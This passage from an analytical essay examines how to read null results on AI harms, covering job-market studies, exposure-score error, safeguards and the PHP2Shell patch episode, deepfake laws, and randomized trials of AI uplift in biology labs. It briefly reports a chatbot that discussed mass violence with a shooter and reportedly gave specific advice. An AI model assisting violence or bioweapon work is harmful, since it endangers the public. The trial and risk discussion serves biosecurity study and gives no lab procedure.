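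| High interest rates hit construction harder | 0.3 from other causes, 1.2 from AI | 1.0 from other causes |
| Offices were shedding staff after over-hiring | 1.5 from other causes | 1.0 from other causes |
| AI also harmed tradespeople | 0.4 from other causes, 1.1 from AI | 0.4 from other causes, 0.6 from AI |

In the last row, office workers who lost their jobs might have retrained as electricians or put off having their kitchens redone. The estimate then misses more than half of the harm to office workers and all of the harm to tradespeople. Difference-in-differences measures how much *more* AI harmed one group than the other, so if AI had added 1.1 points in both groups, the result would have been null.

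It helps to check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, though groups that moved together before a shock don't always do so during one. It also helps to use several comparison groups with different weaknesses. Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young workers who had no degree. Anything that hurt young people in general would have widened the gap with older graduates but not the gap with other young workers, and neither gap widened significantly.

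AI might have harmed all three groups, since older graduates often do similar work with the same software. If so, unemployment among recent graduates should have been higher than in earlier summers, but it had not spiked. Both tests would miss a large harm only if AI hurt the groups about equally while something else pushed unemployment down. That is possible but would be a coincidence, so the two null results together are more reassuring than either alone.

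The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers also compared industries where AI use is widespread with the broader economy. They found that the entry-level share of job postings in those industries in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average, while the share in the broader economy was virtually unchanged. AI may explain this difference, but Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job site, notes that the occupations where employers mostly seek senior workers are largely white-collar, which fits several explanations equally well. Entry-level jobs made up 4.5% of postings in software development in early 2026 and 91.3% in personal care and home health. Software companies and care agencies differ in far more than their use of AI. Software companies were also more exposed to the pandemic hiring boom, the rise in interest rates and the spread of remote work, which researchers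 at the New York Fed link more closely to graduates' difficulties.

### Noisy measures of exposure

To identify which workers AI affects, researchers usually rely on exposure scores, which estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or is doing. Economists use these scores to compare unemployment in more and less exposed occupations, but the scores contain errors. A rater might overestimate how much paralegals use AI and underestimate how much translators do.

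Random errors of this kind do not simply blur the result. They pull it towards zero, because they put some unaffected workers in the "exposed" group and some affected workers in the other, which makes the groups look more alike. Statisticians call this attenuation. In the simplest case:

estimated effect = true effect × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

Here *V* is the variance of true exposure across workers and *E* is the variance of the errors in the scores. If the errors vary as much as true exposure does, the fraction is one half. In that case, if AI makes the unemployment rate 1 percentage point higher among the most exposed workers than among the least exposed, researchers will on average find a difference of half a point.

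A larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. If the interval's upper end is 0.6 points and the researchers conclude that the effect can't be larger, they are mistaken, because the data are compatible with an effect of 1.2. These scores also reduce statistical power, to about 51% in a study that would have had 80% with perfect scores.

The formula applies when the score for an occupation is wrong, not when workers within an occupation differ. One accountant may use AI all day while another works for a firm that bans it, but if the score is right for accountants on average, the estimate becomes less precise without shrinking. The formula also requires the errors to be unrelated to everything else that affects unemployment. If raters gave high scores to occupations that were suffering from high interest rates, the estimated effect of AI could come out too large.

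Fairlie and Wu tested whether unemployment in 2026 varied with an occupation's exposure to AI and with how easily people could do the job remotely. They found some evidence of a link with remote work. This fits the New York Fed's explanation, but the link may partly reflect the effect of AI. Jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can help with, and it is easier to judge whether a job can be done from home than how much AI has changed it. When two causes overlap like this, the estimated effect of the better-measured one tends to include part of the other's effect. To rule this out, researchers would need better data on who actually uses AI at work.

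### A world without AI, or a world without safeguards?

So far the comparison has been with a world without AI, which is the right one for measuring how much harm AI has done. Someone deciding whether to relax a safeguard needs to compare the present with a world that has the same AI but not the safeguard. A null result from the first comparison can be correct and still be useless for that decision.

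For harms that people cause deliberately, such as fraud or cyberattacks, a simple formula shows why:

observed harm = attempts × chance of success × share not blocked

The chance of success means the chance that an attempt would work if nobody stopped it. Suppose criminals use AI for 1,000 attempted frauds against a bank's customers. In one world the AI is bad at fraud, 1% of attempts would work, and the bank blocks none of them. In another the AI is very good at fraud and half of the attempts would work, but the bank blocks 98% of those. Both worlds have 10 victims. If the bank removed its defenses, the first world would still have 10 victims, but the second would have 500.

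We would expect the same number of victims whether the safeguards worked or were unnecessary, so counting victims more carefully cannot show which is true. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is exactly 1. Anyone who cites a year with few victims as proof of either explanation is therefore guessing.

Researchers can tell the two worlds apart when safeguards vary. If the bank's defenses failed for a tenth of its customers, and these customers faced a tenth of the attempts, there would be about 1 victim among them in the first world and 50 in the second. Researchers can get such evidence without deliberately exposing anyone, because defenses often reach some places later than others, and an attack can be tested on a target that nobody uses.

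A recent security scare provided a little of this evidence. In October 2026, word leaked of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. The flaws had been discovered with the help of AI. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) describes fears that attackers with AI would exploit them before they could be fixed, and reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. PHP's developers released emergency patches on October 21, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world. By October 26 nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Irei asks in the headline whether the episode was a real emergency or mass hysteria.

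The lack of mass exploitation can't settle that question, but other evidence narrows down the answer. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts from October 17, four days before the patches, and "mass activity" soon after them. The flaws were also exploitable, since attackers broke into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, where no attacks were blocked. So the lack of mass exploitation wasn't due to a lack of interest or to unusable flaws, which makes it more likely that the warnings and patches prevented real damage.

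How much damage the patches prevented is still unknown. A few decoys can show that an attack works, but not how often it would have worked against millions of sites with different setups. Five days is also a short time to discover and report break-ins. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and these could provide a better test. If sites that never installed the patches suffered only a few more break-ins over the following months than sites that did, the alarm was probably exaggerated. This comparison would still be flawed, because neglected sites may hold little that attackers want.

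Laws against political deepfakes are harder to evaluate, because much of their effect should come from deterring attempts. A server can log a failed attack, but nobody records the videos that people decided not to make. The policy researcher Daniel Schiff may well be right that bans helped keep the 2024 US election calm, but the calm itself is not evidence that they did.

Comparing states that have laws against deepfakes with states that don't may misstate the laws' effect. Legislators may be more likely to act where deepfakes are already a problem, so the two groups of states might have followed different trends even without the laws. A video posted in one state reaches voters in another, so a law that deters its maker lowers the count in both, and the comparison misses part of the benefit. A new law may also encourage people to report deepfakes they would once have ignored, so the recorded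 number could rise while the true number falls.

Even without these problems, there may be too few cases to detect an effect. The New York University archive of AI use in political communications held only 71 examples. Suppose that without any laws 70 deepfakes would have appeared, 35 of them in states that went on to pass a law, and that the laws prevented a third of those 35. Researchers would expect about 23 deepfakes in the states with laws and 35 in the others, a difference that chance alone can easily produce. They would have only about a one-in-three chance of a statistically significant result, and would need about 235 deepfakes to raise that chance to 80%.

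## What did the trials of AI help in biology find, and what do they rule out?

In biology, unlike in elections or the job market, researchers can withhold AI from a random half of the people they study, so they don't have to guess what would have happened without it. Their trials measure uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task when they already have other resources such as the internet. The trials are motivated by the fear that AI will help people with little training make biological weapons. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result did not settle whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the physical lab work.

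### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of its kind, which Hong and colleagues describe. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus. The materials were low-risk and the virus was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 with the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

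The participants had to find their own methods for the tasks and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain a poor result in the AI group.

| Task | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
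|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

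Hong and colleagues registered the last row, completion of all the core tasks, in advance as their main outcome, because someone who fails at any core task has not made a virus. Five people completed all the core tasks without AI, and four did so with it.

This result depended heavily on whether the same people happened to complete all the tasks. Fourteen people produced the virus with AI and 9 without it, while 12 assembled the DNA with AI and 14 without it. But only four people in the AI group completed every task, compared with five in the other group. If two more of the AI group's virus producers had also assembled the DNA, the count would have been six to five in the AI group's favor, and the risk ratio would have been about 1.2. Active Site concedes that one or two lucky participants could reverse the comparison.

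AI came closest to a clear benefit in keeping cells alive, where 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without it. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, gave a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, with a p-value of 0.025. That result is significant by the usual standard, but Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average. AI probably did help here, but the evidence is not conclusive.

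### What the later analyses add

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They chose this analysis after seeing the data. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

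The statistical model's estimate is more favorable than the raw count because the model assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks. Success at keeping cells alive therefore raises the estimate for the whole sequence of tasks. This assumption is a sensible way to use scarce data, but it could be wrong. AI may be good at explaining a routine procedure and bad at choosing pieces of DNA, in which case its performance on the first would be weak evidence about its performance on the second.

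Hong and colleagues also measured how far people got, using one milestone per task that they had registered in advance. The AI group did better on three of the four milestones after the warm-up, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In a more detailed exploratory analysis, they divided the same four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's own summary gives the figure as 16 of 17 steps.

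Both counts are less impressive than they sound, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead carries forward. Some steps were also easy. One required only reporting a start, and another required asking for materials, whether or not they were the right ones. A model that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is decent evidence that AI helped beginners get started, but weaker evidence that it would have helped them finish given more time.

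### How the trial lost its power

Based on simulations run before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people to finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% to finish with it, or roughly 14 and 31 people in groups of about 75. Groups of that size would give the trial 90% power to detect that difference at a one-sided 5% level. Subject experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

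Five people in the internet group finished, so the difference would have been significant only if at least 13 people in the AI group had finished. That is 17% of the AI group, or 2.6 times the rate without AI.

Hong and colleagues express the lost power in odds ratios. The odds of success are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail, and the odds ratio here is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two success rates. From a base rate of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means that 12.3% succeed with AI, and an odds ratio of 3 means that 17.4% do. The trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. Even with the expected base rate of 18.8%, its power to detect an odds ratio of 2 would have been only about 58%, because the researchers had designed it to detect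 a larger effect.

A repeat would need about 315 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 at the base rate Active Site found. Giving people more time might cost less than recruiting that many, if it allowed more of them to finish.

### A difference or a ratio?

The trial's designers planned for a rise from 18.8%, but the actual rate without AI was about a third of that. Whether the trial ruled out the planned effect therefore depends on how that effect is adjusted for the lower base rate. There are several ways to adjust it, and the trial excludes the effect that results from only one of them.

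| What stays the same as planned | Completion rate with AI, from a base of 6.6% | Approximate power | Does the 95% interval exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap of 21.6 percentage points | 28% | 98% | Yes, the gap is between −9.9 and 6.9 points |
| The odds ratio of 2.9 | 17% | 70% | Just barely not, the odds ratio is between about 0.2 and 3.0 |
| The risk ratio of 2.15 | 14% | Just under 50% | No, the risk ratio is between 0.24 and 2.62 |

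The last row is correct even though 14% is more than 6.9 points above 6.6%, because the 6.6% is itself an estimate from five people. If the true rate without AI is 4%, AI could multiply it by 2.15 and still add less than 5 points.

Anyone who cites this trial as reassurance should therefore say what size of effect they mean. Suppose 10,000 similar people tried the same tasks in the same laboratory. Without AI, about 660 would finish. The gap the trial was planned to detect would add 2,160, and the results give good reason to reject an effect that large. The upper end of the interval would add 690, which would still roughly double the total.

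The choice of measure matters even more outside the trial. Active Site gave participants a stocked laboratory, so they didn't have to obtain materials or set up equipment. Among people who had to do all that themselves, perhaps one in a thousand would succeed without AI. An upper limit of 6.9 percentage points would then still allow AI to multiply the number who succeed by 70. The risk ratio is more useful in this case if it stays about the same when the work gets harder, but nobody has shown that it does. AI might help more with ordering and planning than with handling cells, or it might be useless to people who fail for lack of money or equipment.

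### How much should the result change anyone's mind?

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds of finishing and that it has no effect. If they learn only that the result was not significant, their belief in the doubling should fall from 50% to about 40%. The study had 36% power to detect a doubling, so the chance of a non-significant result was 64% if AI doubles the odds and 95% if it has no effect, a likelihood ratio of 0.67. For a tripling, where the power was 73%, the belief should fall from 50% to about 22%.

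The actual counts are stronger evidence. Nine people finished, four of them from the AI group, and the two groups were almost the same size. If AI had no effect, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and the probability that exactly four came from the AI group is 25%. If AI doubles the odds of finishing, each had about a two-in-three chance of coming from that group, and the probability falls to 10%. If AI triples the odds, it falls to 4%. The likelihood ratios relative to no effect are therefore about 0.42 and 0.16. Someone who was 50% sure of a doubling, with no effect as the only alternative, should now be about 30% sure. For a tripling, 50% falls to about 14%, and 80% falls to about 39%.

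People who expected dramatic uplift from the models of mid-2025 should have revised their view substantially in response. But the same method gives the opposite answer for keeping cells alive. The counts of 53 and 42 are about four times as probable if AI doubles the odds of success at that task as if it has no effect. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should end up about 80% confident in the doubling, although this result was also officially null.

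### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Some people took the trial as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to convey in text. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. The first explanation is more reassuring, because a better chatbot still wouldn't give beginners that practice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, gives new evidence on this dispute. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) They and other researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, where chatbots should have been most useful because participants first had to work out at a computer which pieces to combine and how.

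In the AI group, 60 people asked for materials for this task, and 12 succeeded. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and they included the 12 who succeeded. The original coding had made it look as though nearly everyone knew what to do and most could not do it, because it counted 56 of the 60 as having asked for the right materials. Many of those 56 had asked for a larger set of pieces that included the right ones.

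The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original coding. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and that the older models did much worse than the 2026 models on badly written questions. Hong and colleagues had already noted that the models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences, and that the AI group asked for materials sooner but did not ask for the correct ones any sooner.

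As a rough calculation, if all 60 people had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the DNA task, compared with 18% of the people who used only the internet. This is close to a best case for AI, because the people whom the chatbots misled may also have been less skilled at lab work and might have failed even with perfect advice.

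Tacit knowledge may still be important, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the reanalysis weakens any argument that the null result will last, because better models can remove one of the obstacles without improving anyone's manual skill. The 2025 figures are best read as a measure of how much that summer's models helped beginners. Active Site plans to repeat the trial, and doing so with current models would test whether the null result still holds.

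### What the other trials found

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study whose first-attempt results, by contrast, favored AI. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The results after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper describes one more success in the control group but counts two. Staff also helped people who got stuck.

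Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop aiming for statistical significance in such studies and instead record in detail where people fail and how they use AI. The Active Site trial partly supports this, since its transcripts and notebooks were eventually more informative than its p-value. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any uplift is easy to see. This works if AI makes an impossible task possible. If nobody in Active Site's internet group had finished, five people finishing with AI would have been a statistically significant result. But if AI only doubles a very low success rate, a harder task makes the doubling harder to detect.

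The gains from AI are much clearer on biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% for people with only the internet to over 17% for people with AI. The paper reports this as 4.16 times the accuracy, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI outscored the experts.

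The Active Site trial used models of the same generation as the computer study, so better AI does not explain the difference between the two results. The trial's interval for the odds ratio ends at about 3.0 and barely overlaps with the computer study's. AI probably helped beginners less with finishing the laboratory sequence than with answering questions about biology. One reason may be that a laboratory task requires a long series of right actions rather than a single right answer.

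There are also reasons not to take the fourfold figure too literally. Ten people answered the questions for six of the eight test sets, and another 47 did the coding and longer tasks. AI did not improve scores on a long virology task, which averaged 0.53 with it and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because everyone had received the most important research paper in advance. They also say they accidentally left out part of that task's instructions.

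On many of the tests, the AI models alone scored higher than novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 alone, compared with 0.25 for novices with AI. The novices were evidently discarding good advice or failing to get it. If so, uplift could increase just because people learn to use the models better.

Anthropic has run its own trials with PhD-level biologists, whom modest help might bring closer to a dangerous capability. According to the system cards it publishes with new models, access to Claude Opus 4.5 raised experts' scores on a virus-reconstruction task to 1.97 times the score with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists drew up plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was significant, but the graders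 judged none of the plans fully workable. These trials tested written plans, so they can't show whether AI would have helped the experts do better in the lab. They do show that a null result among beginners is a poor guide to how much AI helps people who already know the field.

Older null results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024 RAND reported no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without chatbots. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* described a randomized study of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies tested models that are several generations old, and neither involved laboratory work.

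### What practitioners worry about

Better statistics would not remove every doubt about these trials. In July and August 2025, while the Active Site trial was under way, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in biology and other fields. The interviews are reported in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), which Hong also coauthored. (RCTs are randomized controlled trials.)

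A trial can test only a few of the ways to cause harm, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others. Researchers also can't recruit terrorists, so they use students as stand-ins. The students are paid by the hour and may give up sooner than someone committed to a cause, or they may work harder because supervisors are watching.

Some problems make AI look less useful than it is. People in the control group may secretly use it, since AI is much easier to get than an experimental drug. At Active Site, four of the 76 admitted to occasional use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Participants may also be bad at using AI. An interviewee at an AI company argued that a beginner might gain little now but succeed after six months of practice. Everyone at Active Site had four hours of training, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded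 an image for a model to examine. Still, the people who used AI most did not do significantly better at keeping cells alive, so more use alone might not have helped.

Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations can distort the result in either direction. Those without one may get discouraged, or try harder to make up for it. During the Active Site trial, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it was helping.

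The AI models being tested can also change. During preparations for a study, one interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. In Active Site's trial, the AI group received new models in the final weeks. If both groups otherwise face the same conditions, the comparison remains fair, but it no longer measures the effect of any particular model.

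Interviewees also found it hard to decide what the control group should be allowed to use. Search engines now include AI answers, so giving the group an internet without AI is increasingly artificial. But if researchers let the group use last year's AI, they measure only what the newest model adds. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, because each new model could bring a small, insignificant gain while the total gain since 2022 became very large.

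Finally, outsiders may not see all the results, or enough detail to judge them. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that companies' reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice test or drew up a plan. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. Selective publication makes effects look larger than they are in political science, but it could make them look smaller in biosecurity, because researchers have more reason to keep a result secret if it shows that AI greatly helps people make pathogens.

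## How much should a null result lower the estimated risk of a rare disaster?

The Active Site trial measured how much AI helped beginners on average. The fear behind the trial is of a tail risk, a small probability of a very large loss, which one capable person might be enough to cause. If AI helps a few people enormously and everyone else not at all, its effects are heterogeneous (they differ between people), and the average effect describes few individuals.

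### One user in a hundred

Suppose 5% of beginners can finish a dangerous task with only the internet, and AI doesn't help 99 in every 100 of them but makes the other one almost certain to succeed. The average success rate rises to 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 100%, or 5.95%, which is only 1.19 times the rate without AI. Researchers would need about 9,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A group of 77, the size of Active Site's AI group, has a 46% chance of containing nobody whom AI helps (0.99⁷⁷ = 0.46). If it contains one such person, it will have about one extra success, which researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

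Whether this matters depends on who would attempt an attack. If attackers are a random sample of beginners, AI raises the number who succeed by 19%, and the average is the right figure to use. But the people who benefit may be those patient enough to question a chatbot for months, and such people may be common among serious attackers. If they make up a quarter of attackers, the success rate across all attackers rises from 5% to about 29%, but a trial of ordinary volunteers would give the same results in both cases.

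Hong and colleagues checked whether some people gained more from AI than others, but only on the task of keeping cells alive, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. The effect of AI did not differ detectably with participants' reasoning scores, biology experience or earlier use of chatbots. This is weak evidence that everyone gained about equally. Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a trial takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, and a difference confined to one user in a hundred is far harder to detect. Everyone in the trial was also close to a complete beginner, so the comparison could not show what AI does for people with real experience.

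### Four years without a biological disaster

The historical record is another source of reassurance. ChatGPT has been available for four years, and nobody is known to have used a chatbot to cause a biological disaster. By the rule of three, zero attacks in four years puts the upper limit at 3/4, or 0.75 attacks a year. This rules out a rate of one attack a year, but not one every two years. It would take 1,000 years without an attack to lower the limit to 0.3% a year, which is roughly the risk forecasters discuss.

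Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of four years without an attack is 98.8% in the first case and 94.1% in the second, so four such years should lower their belief in the higher risk from 50% to 49%. Even that drop is too large for today's models, because most of the four years passed with much weaker ones. For models released in the past year, the upper limit is at least three attacks a year.

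The lack of recorded cases also applies only to biological attacks. A tracker run by the group Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and the group links them to more than 70 deaths, according to the German crime-prevention organization Deutscher Präventionstag (2026). *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the counter-terrorism research center ICCT, counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025.

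One of the deadliest known cases is a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died. A Mother Jones investigation found that the shooter had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months, according to *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* reports that OpenAI had blocked the shooter's account eight months before the attack but did not alert the police. If this shooting counts as an AI-aided mass-casualty attack, the count is no longer zero, and the upper limit rises to about 1.2 a year even with no other cases. Some of these attackers would surely have killed without AI, so the 70 deaths do not measure the harm it added. But anyone who cites a record of zero attacks has to say what they count as an AI-aided attack.

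In biology there are suspicious cases but no known attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the case studies concern biological research, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the users were scientists who hid the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant application for experiments that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, apparently at a military research institute. Anthropic could not tell whether any of the research was meant for weapons.

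Cases like these happen often enough to study, which makes them more informative than the absence of a disaster. But they are hard to interpret, because a company sees only its own users and finds more cases when it searches harder.

### Estimating the risk in stages

Because the record contains so little evidence, an estimate has to use evidence about each step by which a person with a grudge could cause an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes such an estimate for attacks by individuals or very small groups. Its model has six quantities: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of people an epidemic would kill. Righetti, who later coauthored the Active Site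 trial, based the numbers on past bioterrorism cases, comparable rare events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

Righetti puts the present risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the risk rises to about 1% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The higher risk estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates, 0.1% for the present risk and 0.6% for the risk with AI.

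A laboratory trial provides evidence about one of the six quantities, the share of people who could make a virus. The Active Site trial's confidence interval excludes a gain of more than 6.9 percentage points, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of Righetti's 10-point threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because most participants were still undergraduates and had only eight weeks. On the other hand, their tasks were easier than making influenza.

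### How forecasters changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute measured how much the trial changed people's estimates of the overall risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results were known, the median forecast was that 12% of beginners would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

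The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The institute also asked what they would think if a repeat of the trial with 2026 models had a different outcome.

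| Trial result | Median risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.3% |
| Actual result, 5.2% finish with AI and 6.6% without | 0.2% |
| Imagined repeat, 25% finish with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Imagined repeat, 50% finish | 1.3% |

In the third row, AI makes beginners five times as likely to finish, but the risk only roughly doubles. The smaller increase is reasonable if much of the risk does not depend on beginners, or if most people who can make a virus will never want to.

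The answers are harder to reconcile. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to finish and put the risk at 0.7% if 25% did, yet put the overall risk at 0.3%. Taken literally, the answers about imagined results imply that the disappointing trial should have cut the risk by more than half. This mismatch is a reason not to treat the figures as precise, but it doesn't prove a mistake, because the two questions concerned different years' models and medians can combine answers from different people.

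People may also raise their risk estimates less after a new result than they said they would. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still gave 0.3%, though it was a different panel and may have disagreed with the first.

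### Was a cut of one-third too large?

The drop from 0.3% to 0.2% is a one-third cut in the estimated risk of all large outbreaks that humans cause. These include laboratory accidents and attacks carried out without AI, which a trial of chatbots can do little to rule out.

Suppose a forecaster's 0.3% consists of three equal parts: 0.1 percentage points from accidents and attacks without AI, 0.1 from AI helping trained scientists, and 0.1 from AI helping beginners. If the trial convinces the forecaster to halve the last part, the total falls to 0.25%, a cut of one-sixth. To reach 0.2%, the forecaster would have to conclude that AI will not help any beginner cause an outbreak in 2028. A trial of 2025 models can't justify that conclusion, because the forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to rise to 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They also answered before Rodriguez and colleagues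 found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

One argument for a larger cut is that the trial also showed that beginners without AI do worse than most forecasters had thought, which lowers the estimated risk from amateurs in general. A cut of one-third could be about right for someone who had attributed nearly all of the 0.3% to amateurs, but it is too large for someone who worries mostly about accidents, governments or trained scientists. For a panel with such mixed views, a cut closer to one-sixth seems easier to defend.

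The published medians may not support such fine distinctions. If the institute rounded them to one decimal place, the true drop could have been from 0.34% to 0.15%, or from 0.25% to just under 0.25%. Forecasters also disagreed with one another far more than they changed their minds. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, although it narrowed considerably in the second. A 0.2% risk is still large for a disaster defined as killing at least 100,000 people, because it amounts to at least 200 expected deaths a year.

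### Beginners or experts?

Some biosecurity writers think the trial tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask a chatbot and can recognize a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before beginners do. By the time a trial detects uplift among beginners, experts may have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior US biodefense researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

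The opposing argument is that beginners vastly outnumber experts. If one person in a million would kill millions given the chance, the United States has about 300 such people, but the expected number among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs is only 0.2. The 300 could therefore pose a greater total risk than the experts, even if each had only a small chance of success and an expert had a high one.

This table gives a rough comparison based on Righetti's estimates. The last two rows multiply his rounded figures, without subtracting the people the authorities would stop. "With AI" means the scenario in which AI helps with both laboratory work and planning.

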